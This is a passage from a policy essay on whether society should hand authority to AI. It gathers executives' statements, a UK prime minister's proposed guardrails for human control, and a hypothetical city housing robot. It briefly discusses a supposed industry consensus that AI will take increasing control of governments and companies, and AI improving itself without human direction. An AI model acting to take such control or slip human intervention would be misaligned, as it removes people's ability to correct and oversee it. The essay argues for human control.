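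Amodei's rivals are no clearer than he is. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that we should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that if curing cancer meant losing all agency and control, it would be "a terrible sales pitch". Amodei accused unnamed chief executives of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. Hardly anyone in the dispute wants to defend a complete handover, but neither Wang's statement nor Altman's would help a city decide whether to buy the housing robot.

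Others doubt that people will get to choose whether machines have authority over them. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, says the industry has a "silent consensus" that AI will take increasing control of governments and companies, though he rejects it himself. In a lecture covered by The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said people share this view because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good. The blogger thezvi, in *Being Against Handoverism*, knows of only one better alternative, which is not to build superintelligent AI. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* argues that a truly democratic process would have started with whether to build it at all. That follows if legitimacy depends on taking part, because a public that can only adjust a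 machine's values has had no say in the most important decision.

On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on governments to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four guardrails, including that AI does what people want and that they can tell when it is going wrong and step in. In September, Donald Trump had written that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Trump's approach would also keep a human in control, but it would make the concentration of power worse.

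Burnham was speaking mainly about AI that might soon improve itself without human direction, and requiring that people be able to step in is right for that danger. But it is a low standard for a machine with authority over individuals. The city could meet it with a monthly error report and an off switch in the mayor's office, but Marta would still have nobody to tell about the hospital.
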